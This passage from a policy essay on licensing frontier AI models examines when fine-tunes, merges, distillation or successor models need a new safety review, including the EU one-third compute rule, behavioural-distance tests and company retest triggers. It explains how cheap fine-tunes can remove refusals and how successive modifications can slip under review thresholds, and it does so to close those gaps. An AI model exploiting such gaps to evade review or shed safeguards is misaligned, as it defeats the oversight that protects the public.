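or about 0 to 20 points. The upper end is just below the 20-point threshold, but the tier has a margin of five points because testers may have missed some of the model's ability. The line is therefore at 15 points, and the model goes into the higher tier. If the developer repeats the trial with 400 people in each group and gets the same success rates, the interval narrows to between 5.1 and 14.9 points, and the model stays out.

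If the authority had to prove that the increase was at least 20 points, a model that raised success from 10% to 32% in the smaller trial would stay in the lower tier. The best estimate of the increase would be 22 points, but the interval would run from about 11 to 33. The developer would have no reason to pay for a larger trial.

The size of the margin should depend on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that a model really belongs in the higher tier, F the cost of putting a harmless model there, and M the expected cost of leaving a dangerous one out. The higher tier is the better choice when

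p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $50 million in delay and extra work, and a missed crossing costs $1 billion on average, the authority should apply the higher tier whenever the chance of a crossing is above about 5%. Nobody knows these costs precisely, but for biological weapons a missed crossing probably costs much more than a false alarm. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, make the same choice about which uses of compute to restrict. They would rather count some harmless work as dangerous than miss work that speeds up AI.

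The sample tier requires evidence that a model gives less than a stated amount of one kind of help. It doesn't require proof that the model is harmless, which developers can fairly say nobody could provide. A developer that can't provide the required evidence faces heavier duties but not automatically a ban. A trial with 800 volunteers is expensive for a small company, so the authority could pay for it, or accept a cheaper test if a model does so badly even with good tools and ample time that a laboratory trial would be pointless.

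The outcome for Anthropic's research threshold would have depended on who had the burden of proof. The threshold, a doubling, falls well inside METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 times, although that interval covers every cause of faster progress, not just AI. Anthropic couldn't have shown that it was below the threshold, and a regulator couldn't have shown that Anthropic was above it.

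## Deciding when a fine-tune or other modification needs a new review

A full review covers one version of a model, and people start changing that version almost as soon as it is released. The developer trains it further, customers fine-tune it, and if the weights are public, other people alter it without the developer knowing. An authority needs a rule for deciding which changes require a new review, and the law has to make someone responsible for applying that rule.

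### The changes a rule has to sort

Training puts a model's refusals into its weights. The developer adds other safeguards outside the model, for instance by filtering answers and closing the accounts of suspicious users. The table shows what the common changes can do.

| Change | Effect on ability | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Further training by the developer | Can raise it a lot, in any subject | Can strengthen or weaken refusals; outside safeguards stay |
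| Fine-tune by a customer on the developer's servers | Usually improves one subject or style | Can weaken refusals, even by accident; outside safeguards stay |
| Changes to released weights | Like any fine-tune, or a small loss if someone shrinks the model | Can remove refusals; the developer's outside safeguards are already gone |
| Merging two models' weights | Can combine the strengths of both | Hard to predict; refusals may not survive |
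| Distillation | Gives a smaller model much of a larger one's ability | Refusals carry over only if the training examples include them |
| New tools or data sources | Lets the model act or look things up | Refusals trained on conversations may not cover actions |
| New access, such as published weights or longer reasoning | More people can use the ability, or get more out of it | Publishing the weights removes the developer's outside safeguards |

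The amount of work a change takes is a poor guide to its danger. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank ways of customising a model, from writing better prompts at the low end to distillation at the high end. Connecting a model to a company's documents ranks fairly low because it involves no training. Yet one of their examples of a likely failure is a maintenance assistant that endangers factory workers by relying on outdated documents.

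*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats tools and better prompting as changes to the system around a model, not to the model itself. This distinction is correct as engineering, but a licence that followed it would require no review when someone connected a licensed model to laboratory equipment.

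### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. Under the Act, someone else can turn a model into a new one by modifying it, but the Act doesn't specify how much modification that takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier, meaning anyone other than the original provider or someone acting for it, as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

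The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. In the usual approximation, the number of weights cancels out:

(6 × N × d) ÷ (6 × N × D) = d ÷ D

D is the number of text fragments in the original training, and d is the number in the modification. So the rule's test for ordinary fine-tuning is whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as much text as its developer did.

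Training a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text takes 3 × 10^25 operations. The trigger for a modification is a third of that, 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 trillion fragments of new text. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the trigger and calls the rule primarily forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* adds that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

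The draft guidelines set a stricter trigger of around 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Fine-tuning the example model on a billion fragments would have reached it.

A modifier that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a default trigger instead. For a model with systemic risk, the default is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, this is only a third of the true trigger, so the modifier has good reason to ask the developer for the original compute figure.

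A new provider's duties mostly cover its own change. It documents the modification and the new data, and leaves the rest of the model to the original provider. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model and manage its risks. These extra duties matter because the danger may come from combining old abilities with new training, just as DePuy's hip implant combined features that each had a precedent.

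The original provider is exempt from the one-third rule. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the original provider does to a model after its large pretraining run, including fine-tuning after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must still keep assessing its risks throughout that lifecycle.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the Commission's document. That may be a slip, or the Commission may have reissued them.)

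### How four modifications can escape

Suppose the model that took 3 × 10^25 operations goes through four successive modifications, each using 0.9 × 10^25 operations. The table gives all amounts in units of 10^25 operations.

| Modification | Compute used | Total of all modifications | Trigger, measured from the first model | Trigger, measured from the latest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
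| Second | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Third | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Each modification uses too little compute to trigger a new review, whichever model's training compute it is compared with. Together, the modifications use more compute than the original training did. If the rule added up their compute and compared the total with the first model's training compute, the second modification would trigger a review.

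The guidelines contain no rule for adding successive modifications together. Nor do they specify which model counts as the "original" when someone modifies a model that somebody else has already modified. The wording slightly favours the first model in the chain, because a modifier below the trigger doesn't become a provider, which leaves the first developer as the only "original provider". If the latest model counted instead, each modifier could use just under a third of a growing total, and four of them could bring the compute to nearly

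3 × 10^25 × (4/3)^4 ≈ 9.5 × 10^25

That is more than three times the original amount, with no new provider at any point.

The Commission could probably deal with one company that split a large modification into four smaller ones, because the compute figure is only an indicator and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. Four companies that each made one of those modifications would be harder to deal with, because each might not know what the others had done.

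The Commission also accepts estimates of training compute with an error margin of up to 30% of the reported figure, in the provider's best judgement. A modifier that reported 0.9 × 10^25 operations might therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the trigger.

There is another gap at 10^25 training operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The modification uses 31% as much compute as the original, so the second company doesn't become a provider under the one-third test. But the total is now 1.05 × 10^25. The original developer never made a model that large, and it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission about the new one.

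### Merged and distilled models

People can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. The guidelines sensibly count the compute used to train both original models towards the threshold of 10^25 operations. If each model took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold.

The one-third rule is harder to apply to a merger. Merging two models of similar size always creates a new provider if the second model's training counts as part of the modification, but merging never does if only averaging the weights counts.

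The guidelines exclude much more of the compute behind a distilled model, because they don't count the compute used to train the larger model, known as the teacher. They do count the compute used to generate training examples with the teacher, unless those examples are public.

Suppose the 500-billion-weight model is the teacher and writes 2 trillion fragments, which a company uses to train a model with 20 billion weights. Writing the fragments takes 2 × 10^24 operations and training the smaller model takes 2.4 × 10^23. The total is about 2.2 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the 10^25 line, although the teacher was well above that line.

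If someone had already published the same fragments, the total would fall to 2.4 × 10^23, about a ninth as much. The Commission excludes public examples because a developer may not be able to tell them from other public text. But publishing the examples makes the teacher's ability easier to copy while lowering the legal total of every copy.

Counting all of the teacher's compute towards a distilled model's total would be too strict, because a spelling corrector trained on a large model's output would land in the top tier. It would be better for a licence to require developers to declare which models they distilled from. If a teacher was in the top tier, the smaller model should have to undergo the same dangerous-capability evaluations before release.

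### Why compute misses weakened safeguards

Fine-tuning the example model on 100 million fragments takes 3 × 10^20 operations, which can be enough to undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The one-third trigger is about 33,000 times higher, so this fine-tune would not reach it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, which makes this worse. Because a given amount of compute can remove far more than it can add, a compute trigger high enough to indicate major new abilities will miss most attempts to remove something the developer trained in.

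Lowering the trigger wouldn't fix this. The trigger would have to be a hundred-thousandth of the original compute to cover the fine-tune above. A shop that fine-tuned a model on its returns policy would then need a new review too, because training takes the same number of operations whether the text is about refunds or nerve agents.

The choice of method also affects the count. Low-rank adaptation, a popular form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, which makes it cheaper than retraining the whole model. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision so the model needs less memory. It most likely makes the model slightly worse, but it could also let more people run a dangerous model at home. In the framework of Pacchiardi and colleagues, neither compute nor the amount of data is a usable measure of quantisation.

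The European Commission justifies the one-third trigger by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its own risk assessment. That division of responsibility is fair for a fine-tune that removes refusals, as long as somebody checks that the provider tested the model without its refusals.

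### Measuring the change in behaviour

Testing the model before and after a change is an alternative to measuring the compute used. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to measure the difference, to help decide when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one under the EU AI Act.

The method they prefer gives each version a score in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

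distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

where a₁ to a₄ are the original model's scores and b₁ to b₄ the modified model's. Suppose three modifications each raise a different score by 0.4. The distance from the original is 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.2, so a limit of 1.0 would catch the third. Looking only at the largest single difference would give 0.4 each time and catch nothing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the sum because it adds up correctly over a series of modifications, as long as later ones don't reverse earlier ones. The authority still has to use the right reference point. If it measured each version from the one before, every distance would be 0.4.

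This method has a serious weakness for licensing. The four areas are broad, and the authors accept that it isn't meant to detect a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks. A fine-tune that taught a model one difficult step in making a weapon might barely change the total. The method would also miss a model that had kept all its abilities but stopped refusing harmful requests. The authors suggest extending the profile to cover propensities (what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), but leave that for future work.

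Their other method gives both versions the same multiple-choice questions and compares the probability each assigns to every option. The measure, called CAPA, corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each question has four options and both versions are right 80% of the time. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 for wrong ones, or about 0.65. If the two versions agree 90% of the time, CAPA is about 0.71. A score of 1 means the versions always give the same answers with full confidence, and 0 means they are no more alike than unrelated models.

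Pacchiardi and colleagues rank this method second because the result depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. That is an advantage for a licensing authority, which could use one set of questions about dangerous biology and another about how to respond to dangerous requests. It could then order a closer look if the score on either set fell below a chosen level. CAPA can't replace the closer look, because a model that has become safer also gives different answers.

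The study sets no threshold for either method, treating that as a policy choice, but it suggests a way to reduce testing. Researchers would apply a popular method, such as low-rank adaptation, in varying amounts to several models and measure how much their behaviour changed. If a simple number predicted the change well, regulators could use that number and skip most of the tests. This might work for ordinary customers, but it is less likely to work against someone who has chosen training data to remove a safeguard, because the experiments would describe typical fine-tunes.

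### Adding a scan for new risks

Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, who studies operations management at Oxford, propose a test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured search for risks that a modification might introduce or increase. They also borrow an engineering method, failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by how severe, how frequent and how easy to detect each failure would be.

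A scan can catch modifications that use little or no compute. Fine-tuning a model on 100 million fragments of chemistry papers would use negligible compute, but a competent scan would include checking whether the model could now help someone make a chemical weapon. The scan would also cover tools and data sources, such as the maintenance assistant's outdated documents.

A licence should require a review if a modification exceeds the compute threshold or the scan flags it. If both conditions had to be met, small fine-tunes would still go unreviewed because they fall below the compute threshold.

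The main weakness of a scan is that the modifier carries it out, and a modifier that expects heavier duties if it finds a new risk has a reason not to find one. Device manufacturers that judge their own changes and put a letter in the file have a similar incentive. The authority could reduce this problem by writing the questions itself and requiring test results for the most serious ones. A company would then have to report how often its modified model refused dangerous requests, rather than just state that it saw no reason for concern.

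### How the legal definitions differ

The EU AI Act defines "substantial modification" only for AI systems it classes as high-risk because of sensitive uses, such as sorting emergency patients in a hospital. A change counts as substantial, and requires a new assessment, if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

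This has a clear advantage over the one-third rule because the Act's requirements stay the same from one update to the next, so a provider can't use up a little more of its allowance with each version. But the Act is inconsistent about how much proof a new assessment requires. Its definition covers a change that affects compliance, while its explanatory text covers any change that *may* affect it. A licence should use "may affect", since nobody knows whether a change has affected compliance until someone tests the system.

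The exemption for planned changes would also be risky for general-purpose models. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can set reliable limits in advance on how much fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt anyone will develop one soon. The part of the definition about intended purpose wouldn't help either, because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose.

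Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats the definition as an answer to the old philosophical question of when something that keeps changing stops being the same thing. In one example, a respiratory outbreak changes the mix of patients at a hospital, and the provider retrains its triage system overnight for about a month. The provider also adds fairness rules and a new kind of explanation, and the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

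Ferrario's criterion supports the clinicians. A system remains the same only if it keeps the same function, the same standards for working properly, and the same level of performance against them. The fairness rules changed the standards, so this is a new system unless the provider had planned for the changes.

Requiring each version to be exactly the same as the last prevents drift, because every version is then the same as the first. Requiring only similarity doesn't, since small differences can add up over a chain of updates. But a strict reading of "the same" would make almost every update a new system, including updates that only improved it. A regulator that allows some tolerance must again choose which version to compare updates against.

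The July FRONTIER text, from the US House of Representatives, defines substantial modification as a significant change in deployment that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its three examples are enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding a feature. The EU's compute test mostly misses these changes.

The definition is partly circular, because it depends on whether a change needs a risk assessment, which is what a developer would be trying to find out. It is also vague about whether training counts. A developer could retrain a model without changing anything about its deployment, offering it through the same service on the same terms. Elsewhere the bill refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that training does count.

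The bill leaves the details to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days after enactment to issue criteria. Large developers would also have to describe in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The developer of a substantially modified model would only have to publish a report and would not need approval. It is unclear whether Trahan's November revision changes the definition.

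A licence could combine the better parts of these rules. The authority would publish a list of changes that always need a review, such as releasing weights or giving a model control of laboratory equipment. After any further training, the developer would run a short set of tests on dangerous abilities and refusals, then compare the results with fixed limits and with those of the last fully reviewed version. A bad result would lead to a full review, but most updates would need only a record of the results. How much total change to allow between reviews is a separate decision.

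### Who should be responsible

Control of the weights is a good starting point for deciding who has the duty. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the European Commission suggests treating this control as an important factor in deciding who has modified the model. The developer usually keeps the weights in that arrangement, can inspect the training data and can withhold the fine-tuned model. The developer should therefore test each fine-tune before the customer uses it.

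Testing the modified model needn't take much compute. If the developer asks the 500-billion-weight model 1,000 questions and each answer is 1,000 fragments long, the test takes about 10^18 operations, one three-hundredth of the compute in the small fine-tune above. Grading the answers would add some work, but a program or another model could do most of it.

Hacker and Holweg would have the original developer test the base model under general conditions and the modifier test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If the developer keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can later check whether a fault was there from the beginning. Hacker and Holweg think the developer generally shouldn't be liable for risks that arise only from how a customer applies the model, unless, for example, the developer failed to warn about known limitations.

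That works well for the risk of a chatbot giving bad medical advice, because the company running it knows its patients and the developer doesn't. It works less well for weapons, where the danger hardly depends on the setting and the developer usually knows far more about it than the customer.

Hacker and Holweg would make anyone who substantially modifies a model liable too. They argue that whoever becomes a model's new provider under the AI Act should also count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised law on defective products. Small firms would get simpler compliance procedures but keep their liability. Liability would discourage an established company from removing safeguards carelessly, since it would have something to lose.

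Once a model's weights are public, only the person who modifies a copy controls that copy, and that person may be anonymous and using rented chips. The authority can still enforce legal duties on companies that sell modified models, but it can't rely on those duties to prevent the worst misuse. Before it allows a developer to publish weights, the authority should assume that somebody will remove the model's refusals, and judge the model by what it can do without them.

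The July FRONTIER text is unclear about whether it covers people who modify public weights. Its compute total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning. Suppose a student fine-tunes a public model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The result counts as a frontier model, and on one reading the student becomes a frontier developer who has to report serious safety incidents. On another reading, the text covers only developers that have themselves used more than 10^26 operations, so the student has no duties. The second reading is more practical, but it would exempt a company that made a small, dangerous change and sold the result to millions of people.

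Of the possible responsible parties, a website that hosts models for download is the least suitable. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to somebody else's repository remains the provider. This is the right rule, because a host with a very large number of models couldn't review them all. But a host could easily require each uploader to name the model theirs was based on. It could just as easily check that any top-tier ancestor had a licence for public release, and remove a model when the authority ordered it to.

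The declarations would also help the authority trace a model's ancestry. Robles could trace the ancestry of only 9% of orthopaedic devices because so much paperwork was missing. Hacker and Holweg propose a similar public-policy tool, a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. The database would work best for companies that want to comply, because others could share files privately or lie about where a model came from.

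## Handling successor models and reliance on earlier approvals

A developer that replaces its own model with a newer one knows exactly where the new model came from, but the authority must still decide how much the developer has to prove again. It can require a full review of every successor, or it can let the developer rely on what it showed for an earlier model. Medical-device law allowed reliance, which led to long chains of comparisons. Refusing all reliance would also be burdensome, because AI developers release models far more often than manufacturers release hip implants.

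### What reliance saves

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives a rough idea of how long a proper assessment takes. Its chapter on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days to design, run and analyse their tests for most risks.

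Suppose a developer releases a new or updated model every three weeks, or about 17 a year. Fully evaluating every model, at 20 business days each, would take 340 business days. A year has only about 250, so a single team would fall further behind with every release. If the team fully evaluated two of the models and spent three days comparing each of the other 15 with one of those two, the total would be 85 business days.

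The authority's own time is less of a problem. The 125 reviewers imagined earlier would have about 250,000 hours a year in total. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow such rules. Fifteen companies with 17 releases each a year would submit 255 models, which leaves about 980 hours for each, not far short of the 1,200 hours the FDA spent on a PMA. Delay and the shortage of volunteers are harder to avoid. The larger trial in the sample tier for biological weapons needed 800 people, so a company running 17 such trials a year would need 13,600.

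### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The closest AI counterpart to a predicate is the EU chapter's "safe reference model". A developer that can show a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model is exempt from some of its duties. The developer makes this comparison separately for each kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

A reference model has to meet three conditions:

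1. The developer has completed a full risk assessment that found the model's risks acceptable, and has sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. Alternatively, the model went on the market before the chapter's publication, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates to 10 July 2025.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the developer has the weights and everything else it would need for a full assessment.
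3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The comparison also has three parts. First, the developer must look for risks in the new model and foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm. Second, the developer must run short benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any of them, apart from a negligible margin of error. Third, the developer must know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the benchmarks' accuracy.

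Under the benchmark test, the developer may disregard "minor increases" in ability that don't materially increase the risk, but the Code doesn't define "minor".

A developer that passes the comparison can skip four things:

- testing by independent outside evaluators before release;
- free access for independent evaluators after release;
- the updated report that the AI Office otherwise receives every six months for a company's most capable models, provided the new model passes for every risk the developer has identified;
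- a public summary of the model's report, where the Code would otherwise require one.

The developer still has to assess the model, justify the comparison when it reports to the AI Office, and report serious incidents. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. Once the company has shown that Opus, the largest, is safe and has applied similar safeguards to the others, it has "very few specific things to do" for the smaller two. This slightly understates the remaining work, since the Code doesn't expressly waive the company's own evaluations. But a developer needn't repeat earlier assessments that still apply, so it could have much less work to do.

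This is a good use of comparison, because a smaller model from the same family, with the same safeguards, will usually be less dangerous than the larger one. The exemption also helps with models that are behind the frontier but above the EU's compute threshold. The chapter's chairs cite estimates that there will be hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. The exemption should rarely help a company's next flagship model, which will normally score higher than any reference model.

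### Whether a reference can itself rest on a comparison

Chains of device clearances became possible because a device cleared by comparison with an earlier one could serve as the predicate for the next. The Code doesn't expressly forbid the same thing for AI models, and its wording can be read in two ways.

On the permissive reading, a model that had no outside testing has still been through the full assessment, because the Code doesn't require outside testing for similarly safe models. That model could then serve as a reference for the next one.

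The stricter reading relies on the rule for when a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers it is dangerous. Within six months, the developer must either find another reference or treat the newer model as subject to the whole Code, which includes completing all "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. If those parts still need completing, a model that relied on the exemption hasn't had a full assessment and can't be a reference.

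The stricter reading is better because it fits the wording more closely and because the Code tells signatories to interpret its terms in light of its aim of controlling systemic risk. But a company under pressure to release a model could adopt the looser reading in good faith.

If a developer treated a two-point gain on a biology test as minor and compared each model only with the one before it, the tenth successor could score 20 points above the only model that had a full assessment. A licence should state that only a fully assessed model can be used as the reference for later models.

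The Code also lets models released before 10 July 2025 serve as references without a full assessment, much as the 1976 device law accepted products already on sale. This exemption matters less than the one for devices because the old references become less useful every year. The chapter's chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most advanced models on the EU market at the time, and few models released now for demanding work would score as low as those.

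A greater concern is that a developer can choose a different reference for each risk. A new model might be compared with one earlier model on cyberattacks and another on biology, much as a device can have several predicates. The general benchmarks limit this, because the new model can't score above either reference on them. The last part of the comparison should also catch a dangerous combination, but only if the developer thinks to look for one.

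| | 510(k) clearance | EU provision |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible earlier product | Almost any device lawfully sold, including a competitor's | A fully assessed model, or one released before 10 July 2025, that the developer knows in detail |
| Use | Same intended use | No materially different way to cause the harm |
| Permitted differences | New technology, if it raises no different questions of safety and the device is as safe and effective | Scores no higher, apart from negligible or minor increases |
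| More risk in return for more benefit | Sometimes acceptable | Not part of the comparison |
| Earlier product accepted by comparison | Allowed | Not expressly forbidden, but probably not allowed |
| Earlier product proves unsafe | Later clearances normally stand | New reference or full duties within six months |
| Who decides | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which justifies its decision to the AI Office |

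The six-month rule is the best improvement on device law. Under such a rule, Ethicon would have had six months after the ProteGen recall to find a sound comparator for its tape or assess the tape fully. But six months is too long for an AI model that might help with weapons, so an authority should be able to restrict the model in the meantime.

The EU provision is weaker in that the AI developer makes the comparison itself, whereas the FDA makes its own finding of equivalence, however narrow. The main check is the AI Office, which has to read the developer's justification and disagree with it.

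### When companies decide to retest

AI companies have their own rules for deciding when a new version needs a serious assessment. The clearest, from Anthropic in October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so doubling both the compute and the efficiency of the training methods quadruples it.

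This rule counted change since the last comprehensive assessment, so small steps added up. If each release had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the third would reach about 3.4 times the starting level, and the fourth would trigger an assessment at about 5.1 times. If the company used no extra compute and its methods became six times as efficient each year, it would reach the trigger in about nine months.

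The interval for accumulated improvements was previously three months. Anthropic explained that this shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough testing and better methods. This is a reasonable argument for fewer full reviews, as long as a quick test can trigger the next one early.

Anthropic dropped the numerical rule when it rewrote its policy in 2026. It now relies on the risk reports described earlier, due every three to six months, and on separate analyses of significantly more capable models. A model used only inside the company requires a separate analysis if its risk of automated research or serious misbehaviour significantly exceeds that of earlier models. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

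These rules also count accumulated change, but less precisely. The model used for comparison may have had only a system card, the safety document released with a new model, which Anthropic intends to be less thorough than a risk report. A risk report published on 1 July may also cover only models deployed by 1 June, so a model released on 2 June that wasn't a significant advance might not appear in one until 1 January, seven months later.

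Google DeepMind has the best reference point of the three companies. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it conducts a "critical capability assessment" before the first external release of a new frontier model. After later rounds of training, it compares new versions with the last one that had such an assessment, so ten small gains would count as one large gain. The total restarts after each assessment, but this does little harm because the assessment compares the model with fixed levels of dangerous ability, not with its predecessor.

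The trigger for a new assessment is too narrow. Google DeepMind requires one only if the model has become materially more capable and the company believes that this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The first check draws on general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size, so it could miss a version that had merely stopped refusing dangerous requests. The company also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to give early warning. If a model crosses one but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. That can be sensible when a test was too easy, but it lets the company postpone the next warning. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes most of the latest changes but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

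The rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) depends more on the newest release. It covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. Since the threshold is fixed, this should catch accumulated change. But the framework's examples include incremental updates and distilled models only if they have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The examples don't specify which earlier version to measure from, and read literally, they would exclude a large increase that the company had expected. A footnote adds that a fine-tune of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

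A further problem arises once a model reaches the highest threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The framework has no higher threshold, so the question for Astra's successors is whether the existing safeguards report still covers them. OpenAI does list every frontier model it plans to release as needing assessment, which should cover the main successors. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework, though the September announcement still used it.

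OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its legal duties in California and the EU, commits the company to deciding every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs updating. It also expressly uses the EU exemption for similarly safe models. The Code lets a developer skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what it can do, what it tends to do, and what its tools and access allow) haven't changed. OpenAI's slightly looser wording requires only that capabilities haven't "materially" changed. If a model had the same abilities but weaker refusals, the Code would require an update, but OpenAI's framework might not.

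The Code has a better trigger for deliberate changes. If a change materially undermines the developer's reasons for accepting a model's risks, the developer must complete a new full assessment before putting the changed model on the market. The test refers to the reasons in the current report, not the size of the latest update, so several small changes can together trigger a new assessment.

### Disputes over releases without a full report

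On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which was better at programming than its predecessor, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate system card. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, acknowledged that system cards were voluntary but called them the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that the model's better performance made a system card more important.

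OpenAI gave a fuller reason in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems team, said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and didn't surpass o3 in intelligence. OpenAI had released o3 two days after GPT-4.1. That month, the company also began publishing safety test results for its models on a public page.

Heidecke in effect argued that GPT-4.1 was similarly safe to, or safer than, a model OpenAI had already assessed. That is a good reason to shorten the review, but not to release the model without a report, because outsiders can't check a comparison they haven't seen. The EU provision would only partly solve this, because OpenAI would have had to send its justification to the AI Office but would have been exempt from publishing a summary. A licence should require a developer that relies on an earlier model to publish the comparison,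 leaving out dangerous details if necessary.

OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as having High capability in cybersecurity. In February 2026, according to Fortune, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the protections against misalignment that its own framework required. The group said this broke California's S.B. 53, which obliges large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these protections only for models that could also act independently over long periods, which it didn't think the model had shown it could do.

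The critics' reading is stronger. The framework's safeguards for High cybersecurity capability include protection against misalignment when the company uses a model internally on a large scale, with no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere, because the description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, and a separate table lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" to it. Under a licence, the authority would decide before release which reports a successor needed, instead of leaving the company to interpret a rule it wrote itself.

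### What evidence can pass to the next model

Evidence about the company usually remains valid for its next model. If the same systems store the weights and the same staff can access them, an inspector needn't repeat the whole security review. The same is true of procedures for reporting incidents or handling staff complaints. But a more capable model may attract better-equipped thieves, so the authority has to reassess whether the existing security is enough.

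The Code goes further and exempts a model from all its security duties if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights are publicly available. A thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free. However, each more powerful open release allows more capable models to qualify for the exemption, and the Code does not require anyone to have assessed the open model. A model that is weaker overall could also be stronger in biology. A licence should apply this exemption only if the open model is at least as capable on each dangerous ability.

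A developer can also reuse test methods and some results for a successor. In the sample tier's larger trial, 400 volunteers attempted the tasks without an AI model. Their success rate doesn't depend on which model the developer is testing, so a later trial could reuse it and recruit 400 people instead of 800. The new volunteers would need to have similar backgrounds and attempt the same tasks, and the tasks must not have leaked into the successor's training data.

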